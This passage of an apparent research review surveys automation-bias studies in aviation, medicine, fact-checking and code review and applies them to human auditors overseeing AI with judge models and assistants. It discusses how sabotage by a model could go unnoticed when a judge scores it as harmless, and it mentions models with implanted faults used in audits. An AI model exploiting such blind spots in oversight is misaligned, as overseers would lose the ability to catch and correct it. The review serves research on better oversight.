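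Seven of the 18 had skipped at least one necessary reading. The other 11 had opened all the readings they needed to tell that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because they noticed that something didn't fit. Those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace.

A second experiment tested whether 88 students had taken in the readings they checked. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, which was wrong, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had been. Of the 11 students who accepted the diagnosis, six had not checked all the necessary readings, four had opened them all but could not report them correctly, and one knew what the contradictory readings were but followed the aid anyway. Of the 77 who rejected it, only four could not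 recall all the readings they had checked.

Manzey and colleagues call the middle pattern "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something directly in front of them. Three of the four students said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis were correct, but it was much lower. They may never have registered the number, or they may have misremembered it because they expected it to be normal, as the pilots did with the engine fire. A recall test cannot distinguish between these explanations, and four people are too few to settle the matter.

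Discounting seems to have been rare. Skitka found little sign of it when she gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down. She told them how reliable each source was, and varied the figures. The students generally followed the more reliable source and had no overall preference for the computer. A version about a car's warning system gave the same average result. These students had no other tasks to attend to, and no auditor receives such exact reliability figures. Still, the results suggest that many commission errors begin before people weigh the evidence, and that the strong form of automation bias discussed by Jovchevski and colleagues is uncommon in tasks like these.

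### How attention drifts away

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey attribute complacency and most automation bias to how people allocate attention. Checking a machine takes effort that other tasks also need. When the machine is repeatedly right, checking seems pointless, so people shift some attention to other tasks. Usually nothing bad happens, which encourages them to check even less. How far this decline goes depends partly on the person's attitudes and workload, and a noticeable failure can reverse it.

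The classic evidence is *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993) by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Participants did a tracking task and a fuel-management task by hand while an automated system monitored for engine faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. For some participants, the system's reliability stayed constant at either a high or a low level. For others, it alternated between the two every ten minutes. Participants whose system had constant reliability detected about 33% of its failures, compared with about 82% for those whose system varied. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently in both conditions, so the effect seems to require competition for attention.

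Manzey and colleagues' second experiment supports part of this account. Of the 44 students who saw the aid fail at the start of the session, two accepted its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who saw no early failure. In the longer sessions, one early failure sharply reduced trust in the aid, which recovered only after about 15 to 20 correct diagnoses. Students who had seen the failure checked more thoroughly throughout, even as their trust returned. But students made no more errors after 20 correct diagnoses in a row than after five, so there was no sign that continued success made them steadily more careless.

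### Rare failures and the job of monitoring

People also miss things more often when there is seldom anything to find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

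Wolfe and colleagues (2007) later attributed most of the effect to people wanting more evidence before they report a rare target, since people's sensitivity stayed about the same. People also give up sooner on images that seem empty. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared, which suggests that many were hasty key presses rather than failures to see the target. Airports try to keep screeners alert by inserting fake threat images into the stream of bags.

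Better automation makes this problem worse, because it leaves people watching for failures that hardly ever happen. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, makes this argument. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to monitor the machine and do whatever it cannot. Yet vigilance research had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changes. People who seldom do the task by hand also lose the skill they would need in an emergency.

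Manzey and colleagues found only weak signs of this loss of skill within a single day. Students who had used an aid that carried out the repair procedure itself became slightly worse at stabilising the system by hand, while students whose aids left that work to them improved. Their ability to diagnose faults did not decline.

Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes decisions by methods or at speeds beyond human ability, its supervisor cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Scalable oversight tries to overcome this limitation.

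### Disputes about complacency

Moray and Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missing a failure does not prove someone was complacent. Even an ideal monitor, who checks each instrument exactly as often as its reliability warrants, will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something goes wrong. Detection rates like those in the 1993 experiment therefore cannot show whether people checked less often than an ideal monitor would. Manzey and colleagues addressed this by defining the necessary readings beforehand. Their students looked fairly diligent by that standard, opening more than 90% of the necessary readings while the aid was working correctly.

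Dekker and Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that "complacency" only renames the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied that the related concepts of trust, workload and situation awareness have measurable, testable effects. Layton and colleagues had already called "overreliance" too shallow a label to guide design. Their explanation of the first flight-planning case is more useful than that label because it identifies the step that pilots skipped and suggests how a designer could restore it.

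Findings also vary between studies. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) found no reliable evidence of complacency when people monitored simulated air traffic with an automated aid, although each person took part in only one session. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found that people with a highly automated aid spent more time checking its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues found the opposite with much the same task, possibly because the earlier aid gave people a fixed period to veto its actions. Manzey and colleagues had also expected more automation to cause more commission errors, but the rates for their three aids, from least to most automated, were 43%, 50% and 36%. In two earlier studies with similar simulations, 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. No single rate from this literature can therefore serve as an estimate for auditors.

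### Reading model transcripts

People can open evidence without checking it, and this is the lesson that applies most directly to overseeing AI. Of the 18 students who accepted the first wrong diagnosis, 11 would have passed an inspection of what they had opened, so a log of which transcripts an overseer opened, and for how long, could miss the same failure. Asking overseers what a transcript contained would be more informative, especially where its contents contradict the judge model's score.

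The route-planning results also suggest that an overseer who receives a finished set of test cases may judge it as a whole, without going through the decisions that would have raised doubts about it. Building even one test by hand could raise questions that don't occur to someone approving a list. Flight-planning experiments can't show how often this would happen in an audit, because the possible tests are much harder to survey than a weather map.

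Reading transcripts is probably harder than checking gauges. Skitka's students knew which gauges mattered, and the readings were always right and unequivocally contradicted the aid. A transcript can be long and ambiguous, and an auditor may not know what sabotage by a new model would look like. Transcripts are also less independent of the assistant than the gauges were of the aid. A Petri transcript records a scene that an AI invented, so an overseer who reads it carefully can still be misled if the scene was unrealistic.

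The figures for rare targets come from people who looked at images for only a few seconds, so they don't predict how many cases of sabotage a careful reader would miss. If people also miss more problems in transcripts when problems are rare, sorting the transcripts by the judge model's score should reduce the effect, because a good judge model puts more of the real problems near the top. Sorting cannot help with transcripts that the judge model wrongly scores as harmless, because they end up near the bottom, where problems are rarest and overseers have the least reason to look.

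The unassisted baseline also differs. In the life-support experiment, 13 of the 14 students without an aid got the critical fault right, so working without one was a realistic alternative. But an auditor working alone could read only a small sample of the transcripts, and might miss a rare fault that was not in it. An assistant that causes some over-reliance may still find more faults than that auditor would.

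## What studies of doctors using automated advice found

Some of the best measurements of over-reliance come from medicine, where researchers can pick cases with a confirmed diagnosis and compare clinicians' decisions with and without a computer's advice. In a systematic review of automation bias for a doctoral thesis, Goddard started with 13,821 papers and kept 74, mostly from medicine and aviation.

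Goddard pooled four medical studies with similar methods. In three of them, doctors read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, with or without an incorrect computer interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in computer-generated or handwritten medication orders. Clinicians made errors in 231 of 427 cases (54%) with the computer output, compared with 172 of 407 (42%) without it. In the pooled estimate, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

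Clinicians would therefore have made most of these errors without the AI's advice. Some studies skip this comparison. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with breast imaging residents, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, including answers the resident might have given without the suggestion.

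Four other studies in Goddard's review recorded clinicians' answers before and after they consulted a computer system. Clinicians replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases, similar to the 38 of 560 in the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. But they usually replaced wrong answers with right ones more often. In a study by Friedman and colleagues (1999), clinicians switched to the correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and away from it in 6%. These studies had no control group, so some clinicians might have changed their minds without the computer.

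### Workload and the effort of checking

The systematic review *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) found automation bias in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis, when the advice was hard to check. This challenges an earlier experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, which suggested that people miss a machine's failures mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. Lyell and Coiera suggest that the common factor in both situations is cognitive load, which a single difficult task can produce. They also warn that few studies tested the bias statistically against a control condition.

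Tests of whether task difficulty affects automation bias have given mixed results. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) found in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* that incorrect decision support in a simulated prescribing system increased omission errors by 24.5% to 33.3%, depending on the condition. Commission error rates ranged from 51.7% to 65.8%. Neither more complex tasks nor interruptions affected the bias. Goddard cites one experiment, by Xu and colleagues (2007), in which people performed better on harder trials, possibly because they inspected the data more closely.

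An auditor reading transcripts is more like the doctors in Lyell and Coiera's review than like a pilot doing several tasks at once. Giving the auditor fewer other tasks may help, but it doesn't make a long transcript easier to check.

### Cancers that the computer did not mark

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a medical image that may show disease, so that the person reading it doesn't overlook them. In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 mammograms with and without CAD and did about equally well both ways. The software missed about 30% of the cancers, which was too few misses to show how readers respond when it misses one.

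Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, therefore assembled 60 new cases. Thirty had cancer, and CAD had missed 20 of those, either marking nothing or marking only the wrong places. Twenty readers from the trial judged the cases with CAD, without being told that it would miss more cancers than before. They recalled 52% of the women with cancer for further tests. To find out whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers had 19 other readers judge them without CAD, and those readers recalled 68% of the women with cancer.

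Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images. The table leaves them out.

| Cancers | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 visible cancers | 61% | 73% |
| CAD placed no marks | 33% | 54% |
| CAD marked only the wrong places | 55% | 67% |

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the groups differed: 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The readers with CAD also recalled fewer healthy women (10% compared with 14%), so they may have wanted more evidence before recalling anyone. That cannot explain the whole difference, because they were also worse at telling cancers from healthy cases. The signal detection formula, applied to the averages for all 60 cases, gives about 1.3 for this ability with CAD and 1.5 without it.

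Alberdi and colleagues think that readers took an unmarked image as reassurance. This was a reasonable inference, since the software marked 73% of the healthy cases in this set, so unmarked images were unusual. But the software now missed two-thirds of the cancers, and some readers didn't notice. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought that it had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the original trial.

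A 2026 pilot study tested the same readers twice, which avoids comparing mismatched groups. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers judge 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool.

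Wrong marks on healthy cases did no such harm. Readers correctly cleared 39% of those cases with the AI and 21% without it. A wrong mark may be easier to catch than a missing one because it gives the reader a specific place to examine. If so, an auditor should worry more about sabotage that a judge model has scored as harmless than about false alarms near the top of its ranking.

Chen's team also tracked readers' eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers using the AI fixated on the image 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without it, and their fixations were slightly shorter. These small differences seem unlikely to explain the loss of almost half the detections, although a few cases in which readers never looked at the cancer might not show up in the averages. Readers may also have seen abnormalities and judged them differently. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection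 aids cancer detection* reports that people in one experiment mistook cancers for benign masses more often when a CAD mark was wrong, but that not all of the laboratory's experiments show this effect.

### Wrong categories and clinical experience

The software in these studies marked places on an image. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested what happens when software suggests a rating for the whole mammogram. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

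| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gaps are very large, but they don't measure over-reliance, because nobody rated the same mammograms without suggestions. If inexperienced radiologists working alone would have rated half of them correctly, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 30. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures to practice, since the AI was simulated.

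The comparison between levels of experience suggests that experience reduces automation bias without removing it. A small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, also suggests this. It tested how nine readers responded when an AI marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

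Goddard's review adds that inexperienced users are more likely to follow computer advice when it is wrong, but also often gain the most from it. Keeping the assistant from junior staff could therefore deny it to the people it helps most.

CAD can also hinder highly skilled readers. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the British trial that had found no average effect. They measured each reader's skill as the share of cancers the reader recalled minus the share of healthy cases recalled. CAD raised detection of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less skilled readers, but lowered detection of the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points among the six most skilled.

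These percentages amount to about 32 extra detections in 1,980 decisions by the less skilled readers, and about 13 fewer in 90 decisions by the most skilled. The gains outnumber the losses, but the lost detections were of cancers that many other readers also missed. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers set the group boundaries after seeing the results, so it needs replication. The result doesn't contradict Dratsch and colleagues, because skill is not the same as years of practice. A tool that mostly finds easy cancers helps very good readers little, because they already find most of those, and it can lead them to miss harder cancers if they take its misses as reassurance.

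### Satisfaction of search

Radiologists have known since the 1960s that after finding one abnormality they are more likely to miss another in the same case. They call this "satisfaction of search" because the reader seems satisfied with the first finding. The paper *Satisfaction of search* used a task modelled on medical image reading and linked missed second targets to people ending their search early.

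An AI mark might have the same effect. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* gives the hypothetical example of a radiologist who agrees with an AI about a suspicious lesion in one breast, stops searching and misses a cluster of calcium deposits in the other. In an audit, an overseer might similarly confirm one fault found by the assistant and write the report without looking for others. However, most experiments on misplaced marks test something different.

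In those experiments, the only cancer is outside the marked area. According to *The message matters*, people then miss more cancers than they would without CAD. The usual explanation is that the mark draws attention to one area and leaves less for the rest. This shows that marks can distort a search, but not that people stop searching after they confirm a correct mark, since the marked area had no cancer.

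Other results suggest that marks don't simply make people stop searching. In Alberdi and colleagues' study, the difference between readers with and without CAD was 12 points when the marks were in the wrong places and 21 points when there were no marks, although the two sets contained different cancers. In Chen's study, readers took a median of 34 seconds over cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds over cases with none, but they may have spent the extra time on the marks rather than on the rest of the image. A direct test would use images with two abnormalities, have the AI mark one, and compare how often people find the other with and without the mark.

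### Language models with planted errors

A language model can give a doctor a diagnosis and an argument for it. *Augmentation or erosion?* raised the concern that the model's fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial, held in Pakistan in summer 2025, that tested what happens when AI advice is wrong. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the original recommendations. The other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

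Physicians who received the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The flawed-advice group's first-choice diagnosis was also right less often, by an adjusted 18.3 points. These averages may understate the effect of a planted error, because half of the recommendations that group received were sound. Consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it.

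Physicians in the trial were still susceptible to automation bias after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because all of them had it. It also can't show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have without AI.

An earlier trial did have an unassisted group. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether access to a language model improved the diagnoses of 50 physicians. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The problem was different here because physicians gained little from access to the model, even though the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

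Physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial seem to have underused good advice, while those in Pakistan followed bad advice. The trials used different models and participants, but together they suggest that doctors have trouble telling good advice from bad, a problem that raising or lowering their trust alone would not fix. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that benefits may be stronger when physicians receive AI training, so the Pakistani course may have helped its graduates use correct advice without protecting them from errors.

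Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring but narrower. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial that compared notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so there was no sign that physicians copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the trial contained no planted errors, and the result could have been the same if physicians had occasionally accepted a wrong assessment.

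### Loss of skill

A doctor who uses AI every day may also become worse at working without it. Medical Economics, a magazine for physicians, describes this as already documented among endoscopists who use AI in colonoscopy. The evidence is suggestive but doesn't establish that AI caused the decline.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after four centres in Poland introduced AI to help find polyps. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the change and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

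The study compared two periods without randomising endoscopists or patients, so other changes could explain the fall. Staff may have been busier in the second period, when the centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies, including those with AI. The patients examined without AI may also have differed from the earlier ones. Even with AI, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures in the second period, a lower rate than without AI in the first. This could be because the patients or working conditions had changed, or because endoscopists' skills had declined and AI made up for only part of the loss.

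If AI caused the fall, endoscopists who had become used to an alert may have searched less carefully when it was switched off, rather than lost skill. They could then recover quickly once they adjusted. A stronger study would randomly assign some endoscopists to months of AI use, then test everyone without it more than once. Lasting skill loss would also make auditing harder, because an organisation can measure over-reliance against an unassisted baseline only if some of its staff can still do the work unaided.

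### When the benefit outweighs the harm

Early computer-aided detection (CAD) was disappointing in routine use. Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography* reports on a US study of more than 222,000 women, in which facilities using CAD had more false positives but did not clearly detect more cancers.

Automated advice can help doctors catch more cancers without making them better at telling cancers from healthy cases. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists caught 32.2% of a set of difficult cancers without CAD and 42.1% with it, but they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy cases instead of 16.9%. Their d′, the signal detection measure of how well they told the two apart, was about 0.5 both times. CAD had mainly made them more willing to recall people, and they could have achieved much the same by lowering their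 own threshold.

Newer AI did better in MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women. The AI sorted mammograms by risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read the riskiest, with the AI's marks to help. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that this method found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44% with almost no increase in false positives. Results published in 2026 showed that interval cancers, which come to light between screenings, were no more common in the AI group. Although the programme found more cancers overall, the radiologists may still have missed some because the AI rated them low-risk.

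An AI can also help after the human reader has finished, when it can no longer influence the first judgement. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes an AI that checked 25,104 X-rays after radiologists had reported on them. Its findings differed from the report in 5,289 cases. Further review by radiologists confirmed 35 clinically relevant findings that the original reports had missed, about one for every 150 discrepancies examined.

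Whether an AI improves detection overall depends largely on how many cancers it misses. Suppose that readers catch 32 percentage points fewer of the cancers it misses, as in Chen's pilot study, and 5 points more of those it marks. If the AI misses a fraction m of cancers, it improves overall detection when

0.05(1 − m) > 0.32m

which means that it must miss fewer than about 14%. If it raised detection of marked cancers by 10 points instead of 5, it could miss up to about 24%. The 5 and 10 are hypothetical, but the calculation shows why an aid can harm detection badly in an experiment with many AI errors and still improve it in practice. It also explains why the British trial and Alberdi and colleagues' follow-up could reach different results with the same software.

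### Feedback and known answers

An auditor cannot do this calculation for a new target model, because nobody knows m, the fraction of the model's faults that the assistant misses. Medical researchers can estimate m because they have a reference standard, an independent way to establish the truth. In the mammography studies, a biopsy confirmed the cancers, and a clear result at a later screening confirmed the healthy cases. Hospitals can use the same information to tell mammogram readers what they missed.

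This feedback is slow and incomplete. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* points out that clinical trials cannot count every missed cancer, because a miss only becomes known if a later scan or symptoms reveal it. Researchers therefore also use "truth cases", mammograms for which they already know the correct answer.

The closest equivalents in auditing are models with implanted faults, such as the saboteurs in Bowman's session and the 56 models in AuditBench. Researchers can use them to measure how often overseers and assistants miss a fault of a known kind. But a tendency that arises by accident in training may look different from one that researchers implant, and auditing has no test like a biopsy to confirm that a model has no hidden tendency to sabotage.

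Like an interval cancer, a serious incident after release would show that the audit had missed something. But if the model's sabotage went unnoticed, the overseer would learn nothing from it. Even when the overseer finds out what the audit missed, the next model may behave differently. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study were experienced with CAD, and some still failed to notice when it began missing twice as many cancers. They had no correct answers to check against during that session, and an overseer may never get them.

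## Reviewing a verdict the AI has already given

In the simplest kind of AI-assisted evaluation, an assistant grades an output and a person confirms or overturns the grade. Google DeepMind tested this by having human raters check whether a chatbot's sentences were true, a task with known answers, using a second AI's judgments. These raters were overseeing an AI with an AI's help, unlike the people in the cockpit and clinic studies.

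Jain and colleagues collected 1,918 sentences from replies that Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and the majority answer counted as the truth. The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts in five steps. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied about each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with this verdict as the assistant's confidence.

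The assistant was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The researchers hired human raters online without selecting for fact-checking skill, and individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among several raters was right 80.6% of the time (84.7% according to an appendix).

### Choosing which verdicts to review

With a gap that large, letting people decide every case would make the results worse. Jain and colleagues looked for cases where people did better than the assistant, and found them where the assistant's confidence was low. They kept the assistant's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and had people decide the rest, at first without seeing anything the assistant had produced.

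With this threshold, 280 of the 1,918 sentences (about 15%) went to people. The assistant was right on 60.5% of those, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of raters. Accuracy across all the sentences rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts. The true gain may be slightly smaller, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

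Routing by confidence doesn't catch mistakes the assistant makes with high confidence. The percentages imply that the assistant made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences above the threshold, which nobody would have checked. An auditor could route transcripts the same way, by running a judge model repeatedly and reading the transcripts on which its verdicts varied. But if the judge model consistently mistook one kind of sabotage for an honest slip, the auditor would never read those transcripts.

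### What to show the reviewer

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the assistant's work could help raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences, even though the assistant was less accurate than the raters on those sentences. They ran ten experiments in parallel, with an average of 72 people in each. One group worked alone. Eight groups saw different selections from the assistant's output, which could include its search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw a debate made up of two full outputs, one for the sentence being accurate and one against. All nine assisted groups read warnings that the output could be misleading.

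The table gives individual raters' accuracy in three of the ten groups. The 45% figure was calculated from the rest of its row.

| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

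Verdicts with reasoning helped most when the assistant was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. On sentences the assistant misjudged, raters who saw its full argument over-relied on it and did about 16 points worse than raters working alone. The gains and losses nearly cancelled, so overall accuracy was not significantly different from that of raters working alone.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an earlier Google DeepMind paper, warned that raters might always defer if a persuasive explanation "spoon-fed" them the answer. The raters in this experiment did not always defer, since they rejected about 45% of the wrong verdicts.

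Showing raters search results and quotations was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, and it did no harm when the assistant was wrong. The quotations may have been useful even when the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from them, and raters had to reach their own conclusion. However, this improvement was the best result from nine comparisons with the baseline (p = 0.023). If none of the nine forms of help had any effect, the chance that at least one would differ from the baseline by this much would still be roughly one in five. The evidence that verdicts with reasoning cause over-reliance is much stronger (p < 0.001).

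Search results without selected quotations made no detectable difference, whether the assistant was right or wrong. Neither did the debate, which suggests that raters may have ignored it. This was a weak test of debate as a method, because raters had twice as much text to read as in the next longest condition and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides.

A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning caused significant over-reliance, while a verdict alone did not. A verdict alone may still be unsafe, because some of the conditions that the researchers judged free of over-reliance had an estimated harm almost as large.

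Whether to show verdicts depends on how often the assistant is right. In the table, adding reasoning and verdicts to the quotations gains 6.7 points when the assistant is right and loses 19 when it is wrong. If p is the assistant's accuracy, the addition improves overall accuracy only when

6.7p > 19(1 − p)

which requires the assistant to be right more than about 74% of the time. If missing a wrong verdict is ten times as costly as overturning a right one, the requirement rises to about 97%. These thresholds assume that people would react to other cases as they did to the 280 difficult ones. Jain and colleagues did find that some fuller forms of help worked better than quotations on sentences where the assistant was more confident. But on those sentences the assistant alone was more accurate than the people it was helping.

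### What changed with practice

Combining routing with quotations produced the highest accuracy in the DeepMind study. The researchers recruited 264 raters to judge the low-confidence sentences with search results and quotations in view. Using these raters' majority votes raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% using unassisted raters' votes. But the unassisted votes came from the first experiment, and people from the earlier experiments could take part in this one. The assisted raters therefore had more practice, which could account for some of the two-point difference.

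In a later wave, the researchers made a fairer comparison by running an unassisted condition and three assisted ones at the same time, with an average of 471 people in each. These raters had become better at the task, with unassisted accuracy rising from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 difficult sentences. Quotations no longer made a significant difference. The assistant's full output, including its confidence, reduced accuracy on the difficult sentences to 70.0%.

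That 70.0% is close to the 69.8% that less practised raters scored with nearly the same material. Practice had improved people's own judgement by about seven points, but most of that improvement disappeared when they could see the assistant's conclusions. This is a discouraging exception to the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' first review, where people and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better than the AI on their own.

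Routing still helped in the later wave, but the two-point advantage of quotations had almost disappeared. Accuracy on the full set was 90.3% with unassisted majority votes on the difficult sentences and 90.5% with quotations.

People could join more than one of the later experiments, and some had practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks, so the results don't show how much practice people need before they can do without the help. The models are also several generations old, and a current assistant would probably be right more often. That should make its verdicts less harmful on average, although its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot.

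### Verdicts in the form of criticism

An assistant can also list specific faults and leave the overall grade to the reviewer. OpenAI tried this with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that commented on code written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs, so that the locations of the errors were known. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors did, even though those contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. However, it also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did.

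Contractors who worked with the critic started from a draft that already contained its comments. They often deleted comments but added them less often. Their reviews were more thorough than those of contractors working alone. Compared with the critic's own reviews, theirs contained fewer invented bugs but were no more thorough. The contractors seem to have been better at filtering the critic's comments than at adding to them, which is a limitation if the aim is to find what the critic missed.

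McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, second reviewers who read its criticism rated the answer substantially lower in 24% of cases. Second reviewers who saw no criticism gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic probably found real errors, but some reviewers may have accepted false criticism. The comparison cannot separate these two effects because there was no independent record of which answers contained errors.

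OpenAI later built a code reviewer that can search a whole codebase and run programs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". They designed the newer reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, even though it would miss somewhat more bugs, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, so they didn't simply obey it, but this figure doesn't measure how often they were right to act on a comment or reject it.

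Reducing false alarms may also shift the problem from commission errors to omission errors. If nearly every comment is correct, developers have little reason to doubt the tool when it makes none. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" and warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee. Their formula for deciding whether a comment is worth making weighs the value of a correct finding against the effort of checking it and the damage from a false alarm. It doesn't include the false reassurance a review with no comments may give, and false reassurance was the main danger in the mammography studies.

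A small experiment suggests that AI reviews can direct attention to minor issues rather than serious ones. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes a test with 29 developers, in which those given a ChatGPT review found significantly more low-severity issues. According to a summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the AI reviews did not help developers find more high-severity issues, save time or feel more confident. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

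### The effort of disagreeing

Someone who doubts a verdict may still accept it if overturning it takes work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Bias in the Loop*, the annotation experiment that the *International AI Safety Report* mentions. They showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted the errors. The results come from the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

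Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They accepted more wrong figures than the other participants, but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. The extra work seems to have made them less willing to reject figures, rather than worse at the task.

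That shift goes in the wrong direction for an audit where a missed fault is far worse than an unnecessary second look. The result also supports Jovchevski and colleagues' complaint about institutions that demand a long justification for disagreeing with a system and none for agreeing. Disagreeing in this experiment required only a single number. An auditor who disputes a judge model's score may have to read a long transcript and write an explanation, which could discourage disagreement more. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group decide whether each suggestion is correct and another group supply the corrections.

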